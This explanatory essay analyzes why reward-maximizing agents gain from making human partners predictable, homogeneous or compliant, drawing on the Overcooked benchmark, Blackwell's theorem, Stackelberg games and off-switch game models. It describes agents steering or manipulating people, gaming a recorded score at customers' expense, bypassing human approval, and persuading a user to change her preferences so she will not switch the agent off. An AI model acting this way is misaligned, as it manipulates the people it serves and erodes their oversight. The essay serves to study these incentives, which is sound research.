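# Why reward-maximizing agents may make their human partners predictable or compliant

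## Agents, partners and what it means to make someone predictable

Many artificial systems need a person's cooperation to do well. A robot carrying one end of a table depends on whoever holds the other end, and a news feed depends on what its readers click. Such a system can raise its reward by getting better at predicting the person or by making the person easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) drew this distinction for content recommendation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In many cases they regard the second method as a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it. Some roboticists view it more favorably, since a partner who settles into a routine is easier to work with.

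*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) gives an example of a robot and a human cook who share a single score for the meals they finish. The cook starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are close by. The pair would finish sooner if the robot made the salad and the cook plated the main course, because the robot is worse at plating. The robot could adapt to the cook, or it could steer the cook toward plating by putting a plate nearby or blocking the way to the tomatoes.

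The robot is the *agent*, the artificial system that chooses actions to maximize a reward. The cook is the *partner*, and the score they share is the *joint reward*. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent or a person has observed to an action. The agent's *partner model* is its estimate of how the partner acts and reacts to the agent. A *best response* is the action that earns the agent the most reward on average, given what it expects the partner to do. Suppose a meal earns the pair 20 points, but only if one makes the salad while the other plates. The partner model gives a 70 percent chance that the cook will plate and a 30 percent chance that the cook will make the salad. Making the salad then earns the agent 14 points on average and plating earns 6, so the best response is to make the salad.

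How well an agent's best response works depends on how accurately the agent models its partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human blunders. In the game with a shared payoff, the agent picks the branch that yields 8 points if the human plays sensibly, but the human does something else and both get 1. When the payoff is shared, the human's mistake hurts both players, most of all if the agent did not anticipate it.

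Such an agent usually learns its policy through *reinforcement learning* rather than having engineers write it by hand. It tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy toward whatever raised the total over time. The total usually takes the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, the agent is *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward matters. The procedure does not distinguish between respectable and dubious ways of raising the total.

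*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) treats the other player's policy as part of the environment, so that player's habits become part of the rules that determine how one situation leads to the next. Carroll and colleagues did this literally when they trained a model to imitate human players, put it in a simulated kitchen, and let the agent learn there as if it were alone. A reinforcement learner learns to change its environment, which here includes its partner. Filling an empty pot and drawing a cook away from the tomatoes are mathematically the same kind of move, because each is an action now that brings more reward later.

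An agent can learn the second sort of move only if its partner responds during training. Carroll and colleagues point out that the imitation model in that kitchen never adapted to anyone, so the agent could not learn to take advantage of adaptation. Real people do adapt. When they played with agents that had only practiced with copies of themselves, the two kept colliding in narrow corridors until the human gave way, although no one had trained the agents to make people yield. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2017 study, also describes how a robot with fixed habits can change its partner's. Its robot reaches for the nearest bottle on a table, and if the person leaves the bins where they are, one of them falls off and the pair clears only the bottle. The researchers assumed a 90 percent chance that a person who had seen this outcome would learn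 the best response to the robot.

An agent can also plan to change its partner's strategy. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), the agent first learns to predict which strategy the other player will follow next, which is enough to react well. It then learns to act in the current round so that the other player switches to a strategy that gives the agent more reward in later rounds.

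### The Overcooked game

Carroll and colleagues' kitchen is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and it has become a standard test of cooperation between people and agents. Two players move around a grid of tiles. At each timestep, a player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with the tile in front of them. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the delivery point. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and they try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out, which was after 400 timesteps in Carroll and colleagues' tests. Hong and colleagues added tomatoes as a second ingredient, and in some of their tasks a soup made only of tomatoes is worth double. If the partner doesn't know this and keeps fetching onions, the pair earns fewer points, so the agent gains if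 the partner switches to tomatoes.

Each of the five standard layouts causes a different problem. Cramped Room has one pot and so little floor that the players get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for a different part of the work. Coordination Ring is a loop of narrow corridors where players moving in opposite directions collide. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pot and serving point on the other, so neither player can finish a soup alone (*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). Counter Circuit is a larger loop where passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around. Researchers still use the same five layouts and 20 points, for instance in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026).

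In the ring, two excellent players can lose time only because neither knows which way the other will turn, so a partner's predictability matters apart from their skill.

### Predictable, stable, compliant, homogeneous

A *predictable* person is one whose next action holds little uncertainty, given what the agent knows. One measure of this is the best achievable hit rate, which Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) define in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems*: for each possible history, take the probability of the single most likely next action, then average over histories. No forecasting method can beat that number. The other common measure is conditional entropy, which *Do simulated agents move like real people?* (2026) applies to people's routes. For a given history it is

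H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible next actions and p is the probability of each. Averaging over histories, weighted by how often each occurs, gives one figure for the person. A certain action scores zero bits and a fair coin toss scores one.

The two measures usually move together, but they are not interchangeable. Xu and colleagues describe a bound, based on a result called Fano's inequality, that turns entropy into a ceiling on the hit rate. For a choice among C actions with entropy S, the ceiling Π solves

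S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1).

Overcooked has six actions, so when a player's choice of action has one bit of entropy, the best guess about it is right at most about 84 percent of the time. If the player chooses between only two of the actions with equal probability, the entropy is also one bit, but the best guess is right only half the time.

How predictable a partner is depends largely on what the agent knows. Suppose a cook strictly alternates between tomato soup and onion soup. Someone who knows only how often the cook makes each soup has a 50 percent chance of guessing the next one, but someone who remembers the last soup can predict it with certainty, even though the cook keeps switching. The order of events also matters in real behavior. In mobile phone records from 45,000 people, which Xu and colleagues review, the entropy of people's movements was much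 lower when the calculation took account of the order of their visits, and the upper limit on how accurately their next location could be predicted was about 93 percent.

Predictability also depends on how finely behavior is described. In another study in the same review, merging locations into larger squares on the map raised the ceiling from about 90 to 93 percent, though people's movements were the same. Similarly, it is easier to guess that a cook will make soup than which tile they will step on next. A claim that a robot has made the cook more predictable should therefore rest on descriptions with the same level of detail before and after. In the robotics literature, "predictability" often means the reverse, a person's ability to predict the robot, as in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020).

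A *stable* person keeps the same strategy from one interaction to the next. Wang and colleagues count two successive strategies as stable if the distance between them, on some chosen measure, is below a small threshold ε. Stability does not guarantee predictability. A cook who picks every soup by tossing a coin has one unchanging strategy, but the agent still cannot guess the next soup. Predictability does not require stability either, since a cook may switch strategies every morning by a rule that lets the agent predict the next one. A partner who jumps without warning between two or three strategies is the hardest to work with, because the agent cannot tell which one the partner is using, even though each may be familiar.

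*Compliant* means doing what the agent's plan calls for. A cook who refuses every plate the robot offers is perfectly predictable but not compliant. Hong and colleagues scripted a partner of this type as a control, one who fetched onions whatever the agent did. Compliance comes in degrees, which roboticists have tried to measure. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) measures a person's "adaptability", their willingness to adopt a strategy that the robot demonstrates. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, track "stubbornness". When the person's preferred path conflicts with the robot's and their stubbornness passes a threshold, the robot stops leading and follows. Complete compliance makes a person predictable to the agent, because the agent knows its own plan. If the plan specifies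 every step and the partner carries out each one, the agent can predict what the partner will do, even if the partner looks erratic to a bystander.

The last term, *homogeneous*, describes a group whose members behave alike. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) stress in *System Neural Diversity* that a single individual cannot have this property. They measure the distance between two artificial agents' policies by comparing the probabilities each policy assigns to actions in the same situations, and the pair is homogeneous if the distance is zero. Two cooks who both decide by tossing a coin are homogeneous by this measure, so a group can be alike and still erratic. Conversely, four cooks who each always follow a different habit are not homogeneous, but an agent that recognizes each cook can predict what that cook will do. If the agent cannot tell them apart, and each is equally likely to walk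 in, it has two bits of uncertainty about what the cook will do. Giving all four the same habit would remove that uncertainty without making any one of them more regular.

### Effect, incentive and intention

People may become simpler around an agent even when the agent gains nothing from it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a clear case, in which an AI affected people's choices without learning or being rewarded. Participants chose between taking one box, which meant giving up a guaranteed reward, and taking two. For 101 of them, the AI predicted two boxes in all five rounds. The share who took one box fell, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose even though its predictions never changed.

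An agent has an *incentive* to make people simpler when simpler people would raise its reward. Krueger and colleagues define an incentive for a behavior solely by how much the behavior improves performance. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a related idea, whether an agent would use its decision to control a variable as a means of getting reward. This requires a path in a causal diagram from the agent's action, through the variable, to the reward. In the kitchen, one such path runs from where the robot stands, through what the cook fetches, to the number of points.

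An agent may not act on an incentive because it has too little data or capacity to exploit it, and some training methods hide the incentive from the agent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish incentives from *intention*, which in their account requires something like reasoning or planning about how a behavior serves an objective. They find no consensus on how to measure intention.

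In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for intention that needs no access to an agent's inner workings. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money and not to destroy the car.

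The behavior of the robot that prefers tomatoes comes close to this test. In the trajectory that Hong and colleagues show, it blocks the way to the onions only until the cook no longer seems to be heading for them, then returns to its own work. By the standard of Ward and colleagues, it intended to send the cook to the tomatoes. It probably did not intend to make the cook predictable, because a cook who always went for onions would be just as predictable, and the robot would presumably keep blocking. Changing a partner's behavior can benefit an agent because the new behavior is better or because it is easier to plan around. An experiment that reports only the final score doesn't separate these two effects, so a benefit from easier planning alone has to be shown separately.

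The test can also give the wrong result. Ward and colleagues tried it on the language model GPT-4, which translated instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The more natural reading is that the added sentence changed what the request looked like, as well as fixing the outcome. On a naive reading, though, the refusal means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

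Because intention is this hard to establish, and nearly every useful system has some effect on the people around it, the question is mainly about incentives. Designers can examine these before any harm appears, given the reward, the training method and some knowledge of how people respond. Removing the incentive to change people is also a more modest step than it may sound. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them as they are. If a friend taught the cook a new recipe, a robot with no incentive to change the cook would be indifferent, while one with an incentive to keep the cook the same would have a reason to interfere.

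## Why a simpler partner raises expected reward

An incentive to simplify a partner can arise even in a single decision. Suppose a robot and a cook each prepare half of a dish. The pair earns 10 points if both work on dish B, 8 if both work on dish A, and nothing if the halves don't match. The cook works on B with probability 0.6 and on A otherwise, and the robot has to start before it can see which. Starting on B earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average and starting on A earns 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the robot's best response is B.

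If the robot could see the cook's choice before starting, it would match it every time and earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 points. It could also remove the uncertainty by leaving the cook no choice. Suppose the ingredients for B sit in one crate, and the robot would lose 0.5 points for the time it takes to put the crate out of reach. The ingredients for A are all over the kitchen, and the robot would lose 3 points by clearing them away.

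| What the robot does | Points before costs | Cost | Points after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without knowing the cook's choice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sees the cook's choice first | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Forces dish A | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Forces dish B | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A robot that can't watch the cook will therefore force them to make A. A scores less than the other dish, and the cook would have picked it less often, but enforcing it takes away less reward. Watching would have earned more than forcing either dish, and the robot wouldn't have interfered with the cook.

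### The inequality behind the example

Let R(a, b) be the joint reward when the agent does a and the partner does b, and let p(b) be the probability that the partner does b. An agent that must act first can earn at best

V(p) = max over a of Σ p(b) R(a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the partner might do. An agent that sees b first can pick the best reply to each b separately, which earns Σ p(b) max over a of R(a, b). The blind agent can never do better than this:

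V(p) ≤ Σ p(b) max over a of R(a, b).

Against any particular b, the blind agent's chosen action yields at most as much reward as the best reply to that b. Averaging both rewards over p(b) gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when a single action is a best reply to everything the partner might do.

The right-hand side is also an average of what the agent would earn with a set of perfectly regular partners, one for each action, who always take that action. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the agent would earn at least as much with at least one of these partners as with the varied one. In the kitchen, the agent earns more with either regular cook, getting 8 with one who always makes A and 10 with one who always makes B, compared with 6 with the cook who mixes.

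However, a regular partner helps the agent only if the partner settles on an action with a high enough reward. If matching on A were worth only 5 points, the robot would earn less with a cook who always made A than the 6 it earns with the unpredictable cook.

V is *convex*, meaning that its value at a blend of two partners is never more than the same blend of its values at each. This is because the expected reward of any fixed action is linear in the probabilities, and V is the highest of these lines at each point. If p is the probability that the cook makes B, the robot's two actions have expected rewards of 10p and 8(1 − p). V is 8 when the cook never makes B, falls to about 4.4 when p is 4/9, and rises to 10 when the cook always makes B.

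Because of this shape, an agent that can only nudge its partner, and looks only at the next small gain, will strengthen whatever lean the partner already has, at least when nudges in both directions take the same effort. At p = 0.6, a small push toward B raises V from 6 to 7 by moving p to 0.7, while a small push toward A lowers V to 5 by moving p to 0.5. Forcing A helps the robot only because it can move p all the way to 0.

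Forcing a dish affects the robot's reward by making planning easier and by changing what the cook makes. Knowing the cook's choice would raise the reward by 3.2 points, from 6 to 9.2. Having the cook always make A, when the robot would have known the choice anyway, would then lower it by 1.2, to 8, because this behavior is worse for the score. Forcing A is therefore worth 2 points, all from easier planning, before subtracting any reward the robot gives up to force it. Forcing B would add the same 3.2 points, plus 0.8 because B is the better dish. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a condition in which the agent sees the partner's choice in advance. If the agent still gains from changing the partner there, the new behavior is better for the score, and not just easier to plan around.

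### Watching and steering

Watching and steering both reduce the robot's uncertainty, but watching spreads out its possible beliefs without changing their average. Suppose the robot glances at the cook's basket, and the glance points to the right dish 80 percent of the time, whichever dish it is. If it points to B, the probability of B rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, and if it points to A, the probability of B falls to about 0.27. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 0.6. Because V is convex, its average over the two beliefs can't be lower than its value at 0.6, and here that average is 7.36. Steering changes the average belief itself, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee that the robot gains from it.

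Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment, or source of observations, more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. A theorem in that paper, which Blackwell credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, shows that this holds exactly when every continuous convex function has at least as high an average over the beliefs resulting from the first experiment as over those resulting from the second. V is one such function, so a more informative view of the partner never lowers the expected reward the agent can achieve. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended a related equivalence beyond experiments with finitely many outcomes.

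QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a version due to Morris DeGroot, who in 1962 proposed measuring uncertainty by any concave function of a person's beliefs. A concave function curves the opposite way from a convex one. Entropy is the best-known such measure, and the robot's expected loss from not knowing the cook's choice is another. That loss is the smaller of 10p and 8(1 − p). It is 3.2 points at p = 0.6 and largest at p = 4/9, whereas entropy is largest at an even split.

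So reducing uncertainty doesn't always increase reward. QuantEcon notes that one observation can remove more entropy than another without being more informative in Blackwell's sense, and some agents would then prefer the one that removes less. An agent that maximizes reward has no reason to make its partner more predictable in ways that don't affect its own choice of action. If the cook varies between two brands of salt and the robot's job is the same either way, not knowing which brand the cook will use doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

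A weak observation may be worth nothing, because a glance helps the robot only if it could change what the robot does. Below about 65 percent accuracy, the robot would start on B whatever it saw. Above that level, a glance with accuracy q is worth 9.2q points, so it beats forcing A once q passes about 82 percent. QuantEcon cites a 1984 result by Radner and Stiglitz that the value of information generally starts this slowly, and that demand for information can jump from zero to a substantial amount as its price falls. An agent with poor sensors may therefore gain nothing from slightly better ones, while an easy way of restricting its partner raises its reward immediately.

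Watching can also take time. If waiting to see the cook's choice reduced the robot's reward by more than 1.7 points, forcing A would again have the higher expected reward. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that learning before acting never lowers expected utility applies only when the learning itself carries no penalty. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the theorem's other assumptions. Learning must leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged, and the agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, for example, may sensibly refuse information that carries no penalty, because some of it could be misleading.

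### A mixed population

The same arithmetic applies when each person always does the same thing but people differ from one another. Suppose 60 of 100 cooks always make B and 40 always make A, and the robot has one fixed policy for all of them. It can start on B every time and earn 600 points in total, or start on A and earn 320. If everyone made A it could earn 800, and if everyone made B it could earn 1,000. Here p(b) is the share of people who do b rather than one person's probability of doing it, and the inequality is otherwise unchanged.

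A system with a single policy therefore has an incentive to make its users homogeneous even though no user is erratic. A robot that recognized each cook would already earn 920 points. Getting them all to make B would then add 80 points, while getting them all to make A would lose 120. Personalization removes the part of the incentive that comes from not knowing which cook the robot is serving, but the robot still gains when more cooks make the higher-reward dish.

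Gradual pressure would fall on the minority first. The robot is already set up for B, so each cook who switches from A to B immediately adds 10 points. Each switch from B to A loses 10 points until only 44 B cooks are left, when the robot does better by changing its policy to A. A system that improves its score through small steps would be unlikely to get past that drop in score, even when uniform A would be much easier to reach.

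### Compliance and the advantage of moving first

The robot may also be able to choose its actions so that the cook's own reply suits its plan, without removing the cook's alternatives by force. Economists describe this as a *Stackelberg game*. A leader, here the robot, commits to a course of action, and a follower, the cook, sees it and picks the best reply. The leader works out how the follower would reply to each possible commitment and chooses the one with the best outcome for itself.

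If the cook cares only about the shared score and can see the robot start on B, the cook will also make B, and the pair earns 10 points without anyone hiding an ingredient. Now suppose the cook likes making A enough to count it as 3 extra points. The cook would most like both of them to make A, which is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to the cook. But once the robot has committed to B, the cook would get only the 3 points of enjoyment from making A, compared with 10 from making B. The cook complies and the robot gets its full 10 points, although the cook would have been happier if the robot had joined in making A.

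More generally, let c(b) be what it costs the agent to bring about partner behavior b, whether through force, persuasion or commitment. If the agent can settle the partner on any one behavior, its best choice is the b that maximizes

max over a of R(a, b) − c(b).

The chosen b is the partner's part in the agent's plan, and the partner complies by carrying it out. If the robot could have brought about B without giving up any reward, the pair earns 2 points less with a cook who always makes A, even though that cook is predictable.

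Because V is convex, an agent that could choose any mix of partner behaviors without penalty would do at least as well by choosing some single behavior. If the penalty is proportional to how far the robot shifts the cook's probabilities, the robot does best either by making the cook certain to make one dish or by leaving the cook alone. If each further step adds a larger penalty than the last, the robot may do best by stopping partway. Suppose the penalty is 25 times the square of the shift in the cook's probability of making B. The robot then does best by raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.8, which earns 8 − 1 = 7 points. Raising it to 1 would earn only 10 − 4 = 6, no more than leaving the cook alone.

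### What the incentive depends on

The agent's incentive to simplify its partner depends on three conditions: it predicts the partner imperfectly, it can influence the partner with little effort, and variation in the partner's behavior is not useful in itself.

A robot that predicts its partner perfectly no longer gains the 3.2 points that come from easier planning. It would not force A even if doing so carried no penalty, because its reward would fall from 9.2 to 8. It would still force B if the penalty were less than 0.8 points. Better prediction can therefore remove the incentive to make people simpler while leaving an incentive to make them behave in ways that earn more reward.

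A simpler partner may also be easier to influence. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that an AI that can predict how people act can also predict how they will react, and so can work out how to manipulate them. They illustrate the risk with a simulated video recommender. Each video and user has five features that represent preferences, such as genre, and five that represent "irrationalities", such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A close match on either set makes the user more likely to watch to the end. Users finished about 77 percent of the videos chosen by a system with access to both sets, compared with about 46 percent for a system that picked the videos they would most enjoy. The average value to users, relative to doing something else, was about −2.4 with the first system and +3 with the second. Users' traits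 were fixed in the simulation, so this is evidence that knowledge of people helps a system exploit them, but not that it leads the system to simplify them. The result still suggests that a better model of the partner is not a complete remedy.

The influence premise fails when steering loses the agent more reward than it gains. In the kitchen, this happens when forcing A uses up more than 2 points, or forcing B more than 4. People may also be easier to steer in one direction than in another. In the box-choosing experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, a constant prediction that participants would take two boxes made them less likely to take one. Among another 100 people shown the opposite prediction, the share who took one box stayed about level across the five rounds. The easiest way for an agent to make its partner predictable may therefore be to steer them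 toward a behavior that neither would otherwise have chosen, as with dish A.

### When the partner knows something the agent doesn't

The last premise matters most for people who have reasons for what they do. Suppose customers order tomato soup and onion soup equally often, and only the cook sees the orders. The cook and the robot earn 10 points if they both work on the soup the customer ordered, and 0 otherwise. The robot can watch which soup the cook starts and then help with it.

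The robot can learn the customer's order only from which soup the cook starts. If the robot leaves the cook free, the cook starts the right soup, the robot follows, and they earn 10 points every time. If the robot locks the cook into tomato soup, it can predict exactly what the cook will do, but the customer wants tomato only half the time, so the average reward falls to 5.

The convexity argument still holds here if b stands for a whole strategy instead of a single action. R now depends on the order as well as on what the robot and the cook do, so averaging over the cook's actions alone leaves out the link between action and order. A cook who always makes whatever the customer ordered is following a fixed strategy, but to a robot that can't see the orders, the next soup is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An agent with the right score would have an incentive to keep the cook on this strategy,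 even though each soup would remain unpredictable.

If the robot can't watch the cook, leaving the cook free loses its advantage. A free cook makes the right soup, but the robot helps with it only half the time. A locked cook always gets the robot's help but makes the wrong soup half the time. Both arrangements earn 5 points, so even a tiny penalty for interfering would make the robot leave the cook alone, and a tiny benefit would make it interfere.

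The robot's incentive to lock the cook depends just as much on the score. Suppose the designers give 10 points for any soup on which the two cooperate, because the system that counts soups doesn't record orders. A robot that reads the cook perfectly earns 10 whether the cook is free or locked. If it misreads the cook 10 percent of the time, it averages 9 with a free cook and still earns 10 with a locked one, so it again has a reason to lock the cook. Half the customers then get the wrong soup, but the recorded score is perfect. If points depended on getting the order right, the same robot would average 9 with a free cook and 5 with a locked one, so it would leave the cook free.

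### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a more general case in which an agent gains by leaving a person free. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to maximize U, but only the person knows what U is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

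Without asking, the robot can either act and earn the average of U, or not act and earn 0, so it can get at most the larger of the two. If it waits, a rational person allows the action only when U is not negative, and the robot earns the average of "U or 0, whichever is larger". By the same reasoning as in the kitchen, this can't be lower than what it gets without asking. By the paper's first theorem, waiting is never worse with a rational person, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

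Neth gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is already 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is then only slightly better, worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

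The person's freedom has value here because their choice carries information about U, as in the soup example, where the choice reveals the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot instead treats the person as approving with a fixed probability regardless of U, it expects waiting to earn only that fraction of the average of U. This is never more than it could expect from the better of acting and switching off. In the dish example, the cook's choice likewise has no bearing on which dish scores more, so the robot loses nothing by taking the choice away.

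#### Noise in the person's choices

Real people make mistakes, and this weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who approves the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means noisier choices. If β is 10, the person approves an action worth 10 about 73 percent of the time and one worth 60 almost always, so serious mistakes are rare. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting changes its expected reward by

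Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

compared with its best alternative. Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The subtracted term is what being overruled would cost if it happened at random. The other term is what the robot gains because the person objects more often to worse actions.

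The robot should wait only if Δ is positive. Δ is more likely to be positive when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices track U closely. Someone who nearly always presses the switch, whatever the robot proposes, is easy to predict but gives it little reason to wait. The researchers contrast a competent adult with the opposite extreme, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has a good idea of what it should do and would learn very little from the toddler's use of an off switch.

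The robot's tolerance for human error can be very small. In Neth's second hotel case, where Rob is 90 percent sure, asking Alice is no longer worthwhile if her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2 percent of the time. The limit for the first hotel is about 31 percent, because Rob has much more to learn there. In the soup example, the limit similarly depends on how confident the robot is about what customers want. If orders are evenly split, a free cook is better than a locked one as long as the cook reads more than half of them correctly. If 95 percent of customers want tomato, a cook who misreads more than 5 percent of orders is worth less to the robot than one who always makes tomato.

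Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. An agent that defers must stop if the person refuses, while one that only listens can still go ahead. If Alice's answers are wrong 2 percent of the time in the second case, deferring is worth slightly less than 40 and listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. The value of information therefore gives the agent a reason to keep the person informative, but no reason to obey someone whose answer can't change its decision.

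Other researchers have varied the model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn a person's tastes from comparisons, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The person can't reliably tell similar recipes apart, so they choose almost at random between two that are about equally good, but almost always pick the better one when the difference is large. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

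However, designers can make an agent too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss of value grew when it had more actions to choose from.

#### When each side knows part of the answer

The soup example is simple because the cook knows everything the robot knows and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that in such cases there is always a best joint plan in which the agent defers. If the agent instead knows everything the person knows, there is a best plan in which it never defers.

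When a person and an assistant each know something the other doesn't, even a perfectly rational person may not get the final say. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and an assistant knows whether a piece of code for deleting files is old or modern. Running old code gains 3 points on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Running modern code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant bypasses the person because a mistake with old code loses only 1 point and, if it always asked, the person couldn't tell which code it had.

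Garber and colleagues found that, contrary to intuition, an agent can defer less when the person knows more, or when the agent itself knows less. Even so, giving either side more information never lowers the best achievable reward. The value of a person's freedom to an agent depends on how their knowledge fits together, so it can't be determined just from how well informed the person is.

In all these models, the person's preferences are also fixed. Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that Rob may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. If Rob could persuade Alice to value the first hotel at 60 before asking, it would expect 60 points instead of 18, and Alice would have no reason to press the off switch.

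## Why learning agents gain when a partner stops changing

The robot in the dish example already knew how many points each combination of dishes earns. A learning agent has to find this out by trial and error, and its experience stays useful only while the partner behaves as before. Suppose the cook makes B every day for 50 days while a new robot tries both dishes equally often. The robot learns that starting on B earns 10 points and starting on A earns nothing. If the cook then makes A for the next 50 days, the robot's earlier results favor the wrong dish. By day 100, its averages are 5 points for B and 4 for A, although neither dish earned its average on any single day.

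Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes it as a change in an agent's expected reward that happens because other agents have updated their policies, even though the task and the agent's own policy are unchanged. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to converge.

One remedy is to discard old experience and train only on recent data. This helps if the cook changes more slowly than the robot learns, but the robot has to start again after every switch. An agent can also try to influence how its partner changes. *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) points out that when several agents learn together, how each one changes depends on what the others do. An agent can therefore steer the policies that the others end up with. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior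 in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents can end up in a repeating cycle of policies as well as at a single fixed policy. A cook who ended up alternating between two soups would have settled in this sense, even though the cook's behavior would keep changing.

### A hidden parameter that stops moving

Wang and colleagues represent the partner's strategy as a hidden parameter, z, which stays the same during one interaction, such as a cooking session, but can change before the next. The probability of the next state is T(s′ | s, a, z) and the reward is R(s, a, z), where s is the current state and a is the agent's action. The partner's next strategy depends on its current one and on τ, the record of what the agent saw, did and earned during the interaction. The agent's behavior in one interaction can therefore affect the partner's strategy in the next.

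An agent whose partner changes strategy has to work out which strategy the partner is using, learn a good response to each one, and anticipate the next switch. If the partner's strategy z never changes, the agent needs only one good response. The transitions T and rewards R then depend only on s and a, which makes the problem an ordinary *Markov decision process*, which standard reinforcement learning was designed to solve. The agent doesn't need to know what z is. A robot whose cook always makes B can learn to start on B without representing any other possible cook.

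An agent learns faster when its partner is fixed. This gain adds to the one-shot gain from convexity, which the agent would still have after it had finished learning.

The agent can keep the partner's strategy z fixed only if the partner changes in a way that lets the agent's behavior hold some strategy in place. That strategy may be a poor one for the task. Wang and colleagues note that stabilizing the partner's strategy should not reduce the task reward in the long run if the agent can do at least as well against the fixed strategy as against any other.

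### Learning how a partner changes

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* describes an earlier method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), that learns to predict the partner's changes and exploit them. A neural network called an *encoder* compresses the record of the last interaction into a code of eight numbers that represents the partner's next strategy. A second network, the *decoder*, uses this code and the agent's state and action to predict the next state and reward. Nobody labels the strategies, but the code comes to represent them because the decoder can't predict well without that information. The agent's policy also receives the code, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize reward over many interactions.

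In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target that moved around a circle. The target moved about 11 degrees clockwise after the agent ended a round inside the circle, and the same distance counterclockwise after it ended one outside. A version of LILI that optimized for only the current round learned to reach the target accurately every time. The full version did better by alternating between ending rounds inside and outside the circle, which kept the target near the agent's starting point and shortened the chase.

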